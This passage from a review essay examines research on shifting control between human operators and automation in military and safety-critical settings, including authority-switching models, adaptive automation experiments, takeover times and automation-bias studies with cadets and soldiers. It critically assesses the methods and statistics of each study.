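At p = 0.1, A/(1 − p) is about 3.33 and H/p is 20. A value of P = 4.5 lies between them, too high for leaving the machine in control and too low for an override, so the theorem prescribes an agreed return. The agreed return has a cost of 0.5, while doing nothing has a cost of 0.

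This happens because the proof, given in the companion paper *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), compares an agreed return with an override but never with leaving the machine in control. When p is below H/(H + A), which is 0.4 here, an override is never the best choice, so an agreed return can be better than an override and still worse than leaving the machine in control. In that case the team should return control only once P passes H + A, which is 5 here, but the printed rule returns it from 3.33. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), an earlier version, contains the same theorem.

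Computing all three costs and taking the lowest would fix the error. The error matters because the printed rule gives control back too soon when p is low, which Banik and Hovakimyan associate with a tired or overly trusting operator.

### Three seconds of simulated flight

To test Flip-Team, Banik and Hovakimyan simulated a small drone descending to a target height over 30 steps of a tenth of a second each. No person took part. The "human" was a control program that corrected errors quickly at a high cost, and the "machine" was one that corrected them slowly at a low cost. The researchers chose the switching costs and set p by hand, at 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next thirteen and 0.4 for the last eight. With those switching costs, the theorem can go wrong whenever p is below 0.6, as it was in 17 of the 30 steps.

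Over 1,000 random starting positions, Flip-Team's average cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human kept control throughout and 45.6 when the machine did. These are reductions of about 6 and 11 percent, although the paper's conclusion gives them as 35 and 47 percent. A cruder rule, which switched control whenever the drone strayed too far from its target, had an average cost of 55.3, which was worse than not switching at all.

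Flip-Team's own win is less informative, because a rule that minimises a given cost can't do worse than another rule when the test uses the same cost and the same value of p. The simulation can show how much the rule reduces that cost under the assumed numbers, but not whether the numbers are right. Control also switched an average of 1.8 times in three seconds, and the simulated human flew competently immediately after taking over. Real operators need time to catch up, and takeover experiments have measured how much.

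The companion paper simulated a car keeping to its lane. Flip-Team reduced the worst-case cost by almost 19 percent compared with leaving the machine in control, but by only about 1 percent compared with leaving the human in control (219.8 against 222.5). A fixed rule that the human always drives would have achieved nearly all of the 19 percent reduction.

It is also unclear what p measures, because the papers define it differently. *Principled Authority Switching* defines it as how likely the human is to use the power to override. The companion paper defines it as the chance that an attempt succeeds, which might depend on a slow interface. *Flip Co-op* treats it as the human's intent, which it says "cannot be measured directly". On the ship, p could be low because the take-back button doesn't work when the officer presses it, in which case the button needs fixing. It could also be low because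 the officer never presses the button, either from exhaustion or because they rightly trust the machine.

Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p by counting how often people choose to override. But in their equations, p applies only after the person has chosen to override, so this count would not measure p. They leave calibrating p against real operators to future work. This is a large gap because the rule is very sensitive to p. In one of the companion paper's examples, overriding was never the best choice when p was below about 0.68, but it was best in 32 of 40 steps when p was 0.9.

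### A simulated cyber strike

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built their model for military planning staffs. It tracks six quantities as they push each other up and down: the human's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared situation awareness, the human's trust, the human's mental workload and the AI's authority. Authority, U, changes at the rate

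dU/dt = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

where T is trust, S is shared situation awareness and σ is the uncertainty of the environment. The three k values are weights.

In their hypothetical case, planners consider a cyberattack that would shut down the command servers of an air-defence network in a coastal city for an hour so that aircraft can get through. The attack could also cut hospital data links and disrupt control of shipping. A human and an AI spend an hour on the proportionality assessment, the legal test that weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage.

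The authors set T at 0.40, S at 0.25 and σ at 0.35, with respective weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. Authority starts at 0.20 and initially rises by 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18 per unit of time. For about half an hour, both partners learned and trust grew. Then trust collapsed and the model rapidly withdrew the AI's authority. The proportionality score was positive only 44 percent of the time, which the authors interpreted as a reason to delay, abandon or redesign the strike.

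Oddly, trust in this equation sets how fast the AI's authority grows rather than how much it should have. If trust stayed at a mediocre 0.40 and nothing else changed, U would climb from 0.20 to its maximum of 1 in about four and a half units of time. U also stands for a share of the work, so a value of 0.20 doesn't show whether the AI is choosing targets or cleaning up maps, and an officer couldn't turn it into an order about who decides what.

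The legal result is even less reliable, because the model makes military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI has. Taking authority away from the AI therefore makes the strike look less proportionate, even though an hour without enemy air defences is worth the same to the pilots whether a person or a program did the planning. The printed workload equation also seems to have a sign error. It subtracts the share of work still done by hand, so more manual work lowers the human's calculated workload.

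No people took part, and Maathuis and Cools assumed every starting value and weight. They argue that the model was effective because it behaved as expected from doctrine, such as by withdrawing autonomy when uncertainty was high. The term −k₃σ guarantees a push toward less autonomy under high uncertainty, so this result isn't evidence that real teams behave this way or that they should. Maathuis and Cools leave validation across military contexts to future research.

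### Why an optimal rule can still fail

A proof that a rule is optimal shows that no other rule does better if the assumed costs and probabilities are right. A test in use has to check those assumptions. Suppose a designer believes that p is 0.5 and P is 4.5. The rule calls for an override, with an expected gain of 0.25. If the real p is 0.1, the same override has an expected loss of 1.55, even though the proof is valid.

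AI agents are reviving interest in these rules. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) suggest using transfer-of-control strategies to govern when such agents act, ask or give back control. They also warn that guarantees proved for one model may not hold when information is missing or tools have unexpected effects, both of which are common in war.

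Better measurements beforehand would help, but people also change their behaviour once a rule is in force. Some users of Electric Elves began arriving at meetings a minute or two early so that their Friday agent wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting. An officer who knows that the machine will take over after 20 seconds might relax and let it, or might answer carelessly to meet the deadline. Either way, response times measured before the rule came in would no longer apply, so they have to be measured in crews working under the rule.

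Formal models are useful because they show what to measure and can match behaviour outside the problem they were built for. Scerri and colleagues used theirs to reproduce the broad pattern of another group's published experiments with remotely operated robots, in which the more autonomous robots coped better with an inattentive operator. This is modest evidence that the model applies more widely, because the results were already known and the model matched only the shape of the curves.

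In the ship example, the model bases the decision to ask the officer on how quickly officers answer, how often they are right, and how fast the danger grows during the wait. With the invented values above, asking is worthwhile only if the officer answers within 20 seconds at least 40 percent of the time. A navy could begin to measure how often officers answer that quickly in the simulators where its crews already train.

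## Does shifting tasks between operator and machine during a mission improve results?

For about two decades, researchers have had people supervise drones or robots from simulated control stations and changed how much of the work was automated partway through. People usually did better with automated help than without it. The evidence that it matters how the moment for help is chosen is much weaker. One experiment that tested this directly found no significant difference between a rule that tracked the operator's performance and one that followed a clock.

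### Help for an operator who is missing things

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 young adults ran a reconnaissance mission with a simulated drone and a ground robot. They identified 20 targets from the drone's imagery, with six seconds for each, steered the robot round obstacles, and answered radio messages addressed to their call sign. Occasionally an icon on the map jumped to a new place, and they had to press the space bar if they noticed. The researchers used these jumps to measure situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on.

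Each participant completed 12 five-minute missions, four in each of three conditions. In the manual condition, participants did everything themselves. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the software also took over at the halfway point, but only if the participant had caught fewer than half of the map changes by then.

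| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating for the mission (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation clearly beat the manual condition, which is unsurprising because the software took over one of the participants' main jobs. Participants also noticed more map changes and had a lower workload in the adaptive condition than in the static one, but their lead on the questions was not significant. The gain in map changes noticed was about 35 percent, although the paper gives it as 54 percent at one point.

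Most of the adaptive condition's lead of 15 percentage points over the static condition must have a cause other than the one Parasuraman and colleagues give, which is that the adaptive trigger responds to each person's needs. Almost everyone missed more than half of the early map changes, so the software switched on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. In those 60, participants got the same help at the same time as in the static condition. The other four missions could have moved the average by at most about 6 percentage points (4/64). The rest of the lead could be due to chance or to some difference between the conditions that the paper doesn't describe.

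The experiment also provides little evidence about the effects of a machine's mistakes. The paper reports no errors by the target-recognition software, and the researchers didn't score target identification after the software took it over.

### Would a clock do as well?

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes a longer series of experiments by Gloria Calhoun's group at the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory. One operator assigned jobs to several simulated drones, rerouted them and analysed their images. In the adaptive condition, the level of automation for image analysis rose or fell depending on how well the operator was doing on five kinds of task. In the comparison condition, the level was fixed. Participants performed better on the image task and on other tasks in the adaptive condition, and they preferred it.

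However, the automation level went up more often than it came down, so operators tended to stay at high levels, where people more easily become complacent. In the next experiment, the researchers made the level easier to lower than to raise. Operators then spent more time at lower levels, and performance was still faster and more accurate in the adaptive condition than in the fixed one.

These results do not show why people did better in the adaptive condition. They may have paid more attention because the level of automation kept changing. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013) by splitting 24 people into two groups. In one group, the level of automation changed with their performance. In the other, it changed at set intervals, at a frequency taken from an earlier adaptive study. Performance did not differ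 significantly between the groups.

The trigger may still be useful, because an experiment with roughly 12 people in each group can usually detect only very large differences. The performance group also had significantly more changes of level, so the groups differed in more than the reason for each change. Ruff and colleagues recommended a "yoked" design as the next step, in which each person in the timed group gets exactly the changes that a partner in the performance group got. Any difference in results would then come from whether the changes matched the person's own needs.

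If handing over tasks at a fixed time works as well as handing them over when the operator is measurably overloaded, the captain of the ship with 12 incoming tracks could order the machine to take the fastest tracks 30 seconds into any attack. The officer would know about the handover in advance, and nobody would have to build a reliable overload detector.

### Calling a play

Under adaptable automation, the operator decides when to shift tasks to or from the machine. The best-known version is the playbook, which Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described in 2007. As in American football, the operator calls a play that the team already knows. *Humans and Autonomy*, a U.S. Army Research Laboratory review (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), describes plays as predetermined software solutions that the operator calls during a mission to handle an immediate tactical problem. For instance, an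 operator might order a search of a road and leave the software to choose the drones and plan their routes.

A play hands several smaller decisions to the machine at once, while the operator still decides whether to start it. This suits military habits fairly well, since officers already give people orders of this kind. The operator can also call no play and fly the drone by hand.

Early enthusiasm for such designs exceeded the evidence. In a report on delegation interfaces, Perceptronics Solutions (2007) called the advantage of adaptive over static automation "well documented", but also noted that few experiments had studied people supervising unmanned vehicles.

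Much of the later evidence consists of opinions. The Air Force laboratory built FLEX-IT, an interface that lets an operator move between flying by hand and calling plays by voice. Nineteen drone operators saw storyboards and a demonstration, and they gave favourable ratings and comments, saying they liked being able to take control and give it back. A smaller experiment tested one of the intermediate modes, in which the operator bends a line on the map to show the drone where to go next. Drawing a path typically took less than a minute, and Ruff and Calhoun report that it required an estimated 90 percent less of the operator's attention than flying the path. That estimate is for steering and depends on a hypothetical flight time.

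The laboratory later led work on IMPACT, a control station from which one person directs a mixed group of unmanned vehicles by calling plays. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017) reports favourable evaluation results. A good result for the whole station wouldn't show how much the plays contributed, because IMPACT also includes new software for assigning vehicles, planning routes and recommending courses of action.

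### Who should pick the moment?

Calhoun's group also compared the two approaches by having the same people use a system that adjusted the automation of image analysis for them and one that let them adjust it themselves at any time. When they chose the level themselves, they did slightly better on a separate task of noticing unexpected changes but took slightly longer over each image. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level keeps operators alert but gives them one more thing to do.

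Both differences were small, and which one matters more depends on the mission. A drone operator on a six-hour patrol can spare a few seconds to change a setting and might well benefit from staying engaged. For the ship's officer, even a one-second delay takes away the time needed for a full check of a track.

The level of automation that participants chose also varied with their personality. Highly extraverted participants tended to pick the most automated level, at which the machine acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones tended to pick a level that required their consent. Two officers with the same equipment and orders might therefore exercise quite different amounts of control, and a navy that tested the system with only one type of officer would learn less than it expected about how the other type would use it.

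When the machine decides when to shift a task, the main danger is that the change will surprise the operator, who may believe the machine is still waiting for consent after it has started acting by itself. Two of the Air Force experiments bear on this, although the experimenters set the automation levels and didn't vary them with the operator's performance. Operators assigned jobs to drones and then rerouted the drones, with high or low automation on each task. They did better when both tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was high and the other low. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which people act on a false idea of what the automation is set to do. They warn that frequent fine adjustments during a mission could cancel the benefit of automation.

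More automation doesn't always save time. In an early routing experiment, operators took longer when automation was high, because the software was imperfect and they stopped to check its output.

Barnes and colleagues describe ways of combining the two designs. Before the mission, the operator can agree a "contract" that sets out when the machine's decision takes precedence. If a missile is incoming, the operator can override the machine until a critical time limit, after which the defences act automatically. The contract reduces surprise, provided the operator still remembers its terms several hours later. The review concluded that shared decision-making showed great promise but needed more research before large-scale use.

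### Soldiers in teams

Most of these experiments tested one person at a time, but armies work in teams. Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, studied 28 U.S. soldiers in two teams of 14. Each team fought ten simulated missions over five days. The teams were split into two squads, each with a commander, three drivers, three gunners, one crewed combat vehicle and two robotic ones. In half of the missions, software alerted the soldiers when switching tasks might help, and a tool let them reallocate the work.

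The researchers scored efficiency as performance relative to workload, and measured performance by mission time. Efficiency rose by 0.54 standard deviations when the teams had the software. Most of the gain came from the team whose members knew each other less well. Its average efficiency rose from −0.70 to 0.00, while the other team's rose from −0.27 to −0.07.

Commanders gained much less than drivers and gunners. This result is the most relevant to command, because the commanders monitored the squad and chose its formations and battle drills. But there were only four commanders, so the result justifies little more than a larger study. The 28 soldiers' scores also depend on just 20 missions, because everyone in a team shared the same finishing time. The software's features were tested together, so the alerts might have produced the whole gain without anyone reallocating a task.

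Another experiment compared two ways of dividing a team's work at the outset. Twenty-four participants defended a simulated base in four 30-minute trials, each working with a human or software teammate. In the operator-driven structure, the participant supervised the teammate, while in the role-driven structure, the two worked as a team with separate roles. Role-driven teams performed better on every measure and had a lower workload. Teams with a software teammate performed about as well as all-human ones, although participants trusted a human teammate more.

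If the roles stay the same throughout a mission, the role-driven structure is close to a fixed allocation. Its success would then be evidence against having the operator continually assign tasks, and would suggest that a good initial division of labour may remove much of the need for switching. The experiment didn't test what happens when a teammate drops out or becomes overloaded, which is when a fixed division works worst.

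### STAR-SKY: four pilots and 24 strikes?

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study using STAR-SKY, a flight simulator for testing how pilots and AI share control. The researchers work at the defence company Thales, a French air force research centre and the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter against several ground targets. They also had to refuel in the air, stay out of no-fly zones, avoid surface-to-air missiles and use information from a drone.

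In the reference condition, participants flew with no assistance. In the manual condition, which was adaptable automation despite its name, they could switch on a simple autopilot that held altitude and heading. In the dynamic condition, an AI recommended when it should take over, and the participant accepted or refused.

| Condition | Performance score | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) | Alertness (out of 5) |
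|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 64.37% | 33.33% | 14.37 | 2.75 |
| Manual | 81.25% | 12.5% | 13.37 | 3 |
| Dynamic | 88.75% | 8.3% | 12.62 | 4.37 |

Paul and colleagues write that the results demonstrate that more autonomy improves performance, but they don't report the number of participants, the spread of scores or any significance tests. The averages appear to come from eight flights per condition. Since each participant flew every condition twice, there were perhaps four participants. Scores such as 64.37 and 14.37 match 515/8 and 115/8 with the last digit cut off, and the other scores in the table fit the same pattern. The missed strikes match 8, 3 and 2 misses out of 24, which would be three targets on each of eight flights.

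If so, the difference between the autopilot and the AI is a single strike. The gap between no assistance and the AI is larger, at 8 misses against 2. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time even if the strikes were independent, which they weren't, because the same few people made all of them.

The order of the flights is a further problem, because practice alone would produce the same ranking. Every participant flew the reference, manual and dynamic conditions in that order, then repeated the sequence. On average, the dynamic flights came two places later than the reference flights, and the first flight, after only 20 minutes of training, was always unassisted. The mission scenario also stayed the same apart from details such as map coordinates and radio frequencies.

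The researchers could use their existing data to partly check whether practice explains the results, by comparing the third flight, which was the first dynamic one, with the fourth, which was the second reference flight. If participants did clearly worse on the fourth, practice can't be the whole explanation. Readers can't make this comparison because the published averages combine both flights in each condition.

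A larger study with a shuffled order still wouldn't isolate the effect of letting an AI choose when to switch, because the AI could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, while the autopilot handled only altitude and heading. A fairer test would give the automation the same flying ability in both conditions and change only who suggests using it. It would also include flights with the automation on throughout, to see whether switching helps at all. It would record how often pilots accepted the AI's recommendations, a kind of measure Paul and colleagues propose for later work.

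STAR-SKY can also let the AI take control on its own under preset criteria. The pilot study has no results for this mode, the one that matters most when a person has no time to accept a recommendation.

### From steering to command

In these experiments the machine mostly took over steering, sorting images, labelling targets or planning routes. These tasks suit the laboratory because they recur every few seconds and researchers can score each answer as right or wrong. A commander's decisions are rarer and harder to score. People may disagree, even afterwards, about whether to commit the reserve or fire at a track near a civil air route, and the commander is accountable for the result. In STAR-SKY, participants handed over the flying, but the air task order had already specified what to strike.

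The experiments are still relevant to command in some ways. A captain can lose track of what the automation is doing, just as a drone operator can, and freeing a commander from routine work should leave more attention for hard decisions. But the experiments can't show whether handing over a decision about the use of force improves the decision or only speeds it up.

Research on naval command is more relevant, but researchers have trouble deciding when authority should shift. According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, workload is generally the reason for changing who has authority, yet researchers find it difficult to define. Steering tasks offer an easy substitute for workload, such as how far the vehicle has drifted off course, but an officer thinking hard about one ambiguous track may look idle.

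The most recent attempt, and one of the closest to a commander's problem, is *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO. The researchers built two interfaces for controlling a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. In one, the software proposed tasks and the operator chose among them, while in the other, the operator set goals and the software started tasks itself. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that moved from low urgency to an acute threat, and neither interface was better throughout. The researchers then combined the interfaces, and two more experts evaluated the result. The experts preferred different amounts of automation for different steps of a decision.

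The study gathered four experts' opinions on what looks sensible, but it didn't test whether crews make better decisions with the combined design. Van Tuijn and colleagues say their claims for the design still need full evaluation.

The boats' "human-approved execution" mode, used for safety-critical actions, warrants a separate test. In this mode, the software acts once the operator approves or a visible countdown runs out without a veto. An operator busy with another boat or no longer looking at the screen would therefore count as having approved. On the ship, any countdown shorter than the officer's 15-second check would rule out an informed veto.

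## Can people take authority back in time and use it well?

A takeover can fail because the person acts too late to change the outcome, or because they act in time but approve whatever the machine proposes. Researchers have measured the first problem in more than a hundred driving studies. The evidence on the second is newer and less consistent. In some experiments, people gave up correct answers because a machine disagreed with them, even though its disagreements were random. In others, military participants ignored the machine or trusted it less than a human analyst.

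### What watching does to a person

People who watch a machine decide tend to understand the situation less well than people who decide for themselves. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) demonstrated this with a car-navigation task in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants had varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, until the system failed. Those who had used full automation then took longer to decide, and their situation awareness had been lower. They had noticed the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that participants had gone from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

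A better display may therefore not be enough for an officer who takes back control of a ship's air defence. The officer could read the speed and height of all 12 tracks correctly and still not realize that four of them are flying as a group.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Linda Onnasch and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after the automation failed got worse. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

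This trade-off may not apply everywhere. Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that they did not find it among licensed operators in a nuclear-plant simulator. Experienced crews doing realistic work may cope better than the students who take part in many laboratory studies.

### Seconds to take the wheel

The best measurements of takeover time come from automated driving. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road.

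These times end when the driver first acts, such as by turning the wheel or braking. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In a 2017 experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. The averages in other studies are therefore short partly because emergencies forced drivers to hurry.

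Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia (2022) pooled 51 experiments that measured how well drivers took over as well as how fast. Drivers took over less well if they had been doing another task, especially one that used the same abilities as driving, such as vision. The evidence that a shorter warning harmed performance was weak. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover had no effect.

In most of these experiments, the car asks for help. An officer on the loop may have to notice the problem unprompted. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied when people step in without being asked. Twenty-seven participants watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each by giving it a new point to head for. Novices stepped in earlier, while more experienced people waited until closer to when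 the robot got stuck, to give it more time to solve the problem itself.

Waiting to intervene is reasonable when a robot is stuck but could be fatal when a missile is incoming. The evidence is also thin, because only five participants counted as experienced. The statistics appear to treat each person's four interventions as independent (27 × 4 = 108 observations), which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

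### From the road to the command post

The factors that slow drivers probably matter in a command post too. An officer who is writing a report when the alarm sounds will take over more slowly than one who is following the attack, and practice should help both. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more where the average was longer. A navy should therefore plan for its slowest officers, since an average of 10 seconds could include many takeovers that last 20.

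The average takeover time for drivers doesn't carry over to command, where it is best treated as an optimistic figure. A driver looks up and sees the road, but an officer has to rebuild a picture of things that are out of sight, including which tracks the machine has already fired at. A driver's first action is also often just to brake, which is usually safe, while holding fire may not be.

In the earlier ship example, two tracks turned away and left the officer with 30 seconds to spare, enough for two 15-second checks. If the officer loses even the optimistic 2.7 seconds reorienting, 27.3 seconds remain, enough for only one full check.

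### When the machine disagrees at random

A person who takes over in time may still defer to the machine. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

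| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance mattered little. In the first experiment, a life-size robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the second, people reversed their answers 65.1 percent of the time even when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Random agreement raised participants' confidence in their answers by about 16 percentage points.

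Participants didn't defer completely. If their initial accuracy was the same whether or not the robot went on to disagree, the first experiment's averages imply that they reversed about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones when it disagreed. The second experiment's averages are harder to reconcile. Holbrook and colleagues report that people reversed wrong answers more often than right ones. That should have left accuracy above about 45 percent, the result of reversing both equally often, but they report 41.3 percent.

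Deferring was reasonable from the participants' point of view, because they were unsure of their memory and rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. That also makes the result worrying, because an unsure officer is especially likely to want advice and, without feedback, cannot discover if the advice is worthless.

### Cadets against the public

The participants in those experiments were students and members of the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied future officers in *What is Human in Judgment?*, giving 236 West Point cadets an aircraft-recognition task. Cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. In most trials, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

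Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, and published it in 2024. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, while those who knew least tended to distrust AI and those who knew a lot were better calibrated. For the cadet study, the researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from this sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

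Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of the easier trials, and cadets did so in 3.9 percent. But the totals behind these percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives estimated rates of 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets. The cadets were also much better at the task, answering 77 percent correctly in practice compared with 52 percent for the public. With two possible answers, 52 percent is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but it can't account for every difference between cadets in 2025 and civilians in 2022.

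Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. That figure probably includes people who already agreed with the AI. The experiment should have produced about 524 easier trials in which cadets received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), and the comparison uses 516, so the researchers can't have excluded many cases of agreement. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would then be counted as rejecting correct advice.

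### Soldiers who trust their own eyes

The machine influenced Australian cadets even less. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets watch short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decide whether to shoot. Some films had correct or incorrect labels of the kind that image-recognition software produces. Neither kind made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly.

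In one set of films, cadets made enough mistakes that correct labels could have helped considerably. If the published model is an ordinary logistic regression, it implies that in the clearer version of these films, cadets chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29 percent when he carried a camera. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate label effects. Dobos and colleagues had also warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

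These results fit with Holbrook's if people rely on a machine mainly when they can't check for themselves. The Australian cadets could look at the object in the stranger's hands, and the West Point cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features, but Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. The studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is a hypothesis. If true, it would be troubling for air defence at sea, because a ship's air-defence officer usually can't see the aircraft and depends on the same sensors as the machine.

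*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, has the largest military sample. The researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that they found no automation bias, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

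This is strong evidence against assuming that soldiers will always defer to a machine, although it seems at odds with disputed wartime reports of approvals within seconds. But comparing approval rates for two sources can't show whether people reject the right strikes, because an officer who turned down every fifth AI recommendation without reading it would also look averse to AI.

People may defer to a human adviser as readily as to a robot. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 U.S. cadets spent three months in a command-and-control simulation with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a dilemma with five options for trading soldiers' lives against civilians'. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one changed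 their answers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

The robot and the human persuaded almost the same share of cadets, 49 and 48 percent, although a group of 21 is too small to rule out a moderate difference. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because someone kept asking. If the result holds up, replacing the machine with a human adviser wouldn't by itself make the commander's judgment more independent.

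### Sharing moral decisions

TNO, whose researchers designed the interfaces for uncrewed boats, has also studied how a person's control changes when a machine takes over some or all of a set of moral decisions. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) tested three designs with experienced ambulance nurses. The task was to assign 16 simulated patients to intensive care, a ward or home during a pandemic, with too few beds for everyone. In the first design, the software gave advice. In the second, it handled routine cases and passed the morally difficult ones to the nurse, who could change how the cases were divided. In the third, it made every decision according to values the nurse had chosen beforehand, while the nurse supervised.

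The second design switched control based on the content of the decision instead of the person's workload. The software scored each patient by the severity of their symptoms, then adjusted the score by a quarter of a point for each of four traits, such as age. It passed the choice to the nurse if two patients had the same score and only one bed was left. This rule was simple enough to program, but it could miss morally difficult choices when the scores weren't tied. For example, a quarter-point for being under 60 could be enough to leave a life-or-death choice to the software.

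The nurses felt in control when they could quickly see the consequences of decisions, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences appeared much later. Van der Waa and colleagues interviewed the nurses and asked them to think aloud, so their evidence doesn't show how large the differences were.

A follow-up by Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tested the three designs with 21 people from outside medicine. Each participant completed four rounds, one without the software and one with each design. Each round had 16 patients, three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. The researchers recorded how much control participants felt, whether decisions followed ethical guidelines, and whether they matched the participants' own values. Participants felt more in control and followed the guidelines better when the software advised them or handled only the patients they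 assigned to it than when it decided alone.

Participants also reported the lowest moral burden when the software made all the decisions. A low burden is a poor sign of success, because people may feel relieved when they have stopped judging. Following the guidelines doesn't prove deliberate human control either, because a team could comply by coincidence, as Van den Bosch and colleagues point out.

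In another experiment, *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 72 people worked with software in simulated firefighting. Human control and moral trust were again higher when the software was less autonomous. The design that gives people the most control also takes the most of their time, which is a problem for the ship's officer.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Explanations are a popular remedy. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information eliminated the gap in approval between human and AI sources. That helps if the AI deserves more trust, but the same explanation could also persuade people to approve a bad strike. Explanations also take time to read. The TNO nurses made little use of them during the task, though they called them useful afterwards. Weaver and DeLucia likewise found that extra information didn't improve drivers' takeovers.

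Displays of the machine's confidence have had mixed results. The West Point cadets changed their answers after 8.5 percent of recommendations from a source described as thoroughly tested, and 4.6 percent from one described as still in testing. For the public, the figures were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. But they randomized the accuracy of the advice separately from the label, so in this experiment, advice labeled "thoroughly tested" was no more likely to be right.

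Even an accurate display can make people less careful. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, although they gave AI predictions too little weight overall. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and showed people its prediction for the rest, which they decided. The ship's officer could follow this policy by handing over the tracks that the machine classifies with most confidence, but jamming could still make the policy fail.

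The cadets' low error rate makes training look promising, but nobody assigned training at random, and West Point students differ from the public in many ways. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). There is better evidence that practice helps people take over faster, because Zhang and colleagues found this effect across driving experiments.

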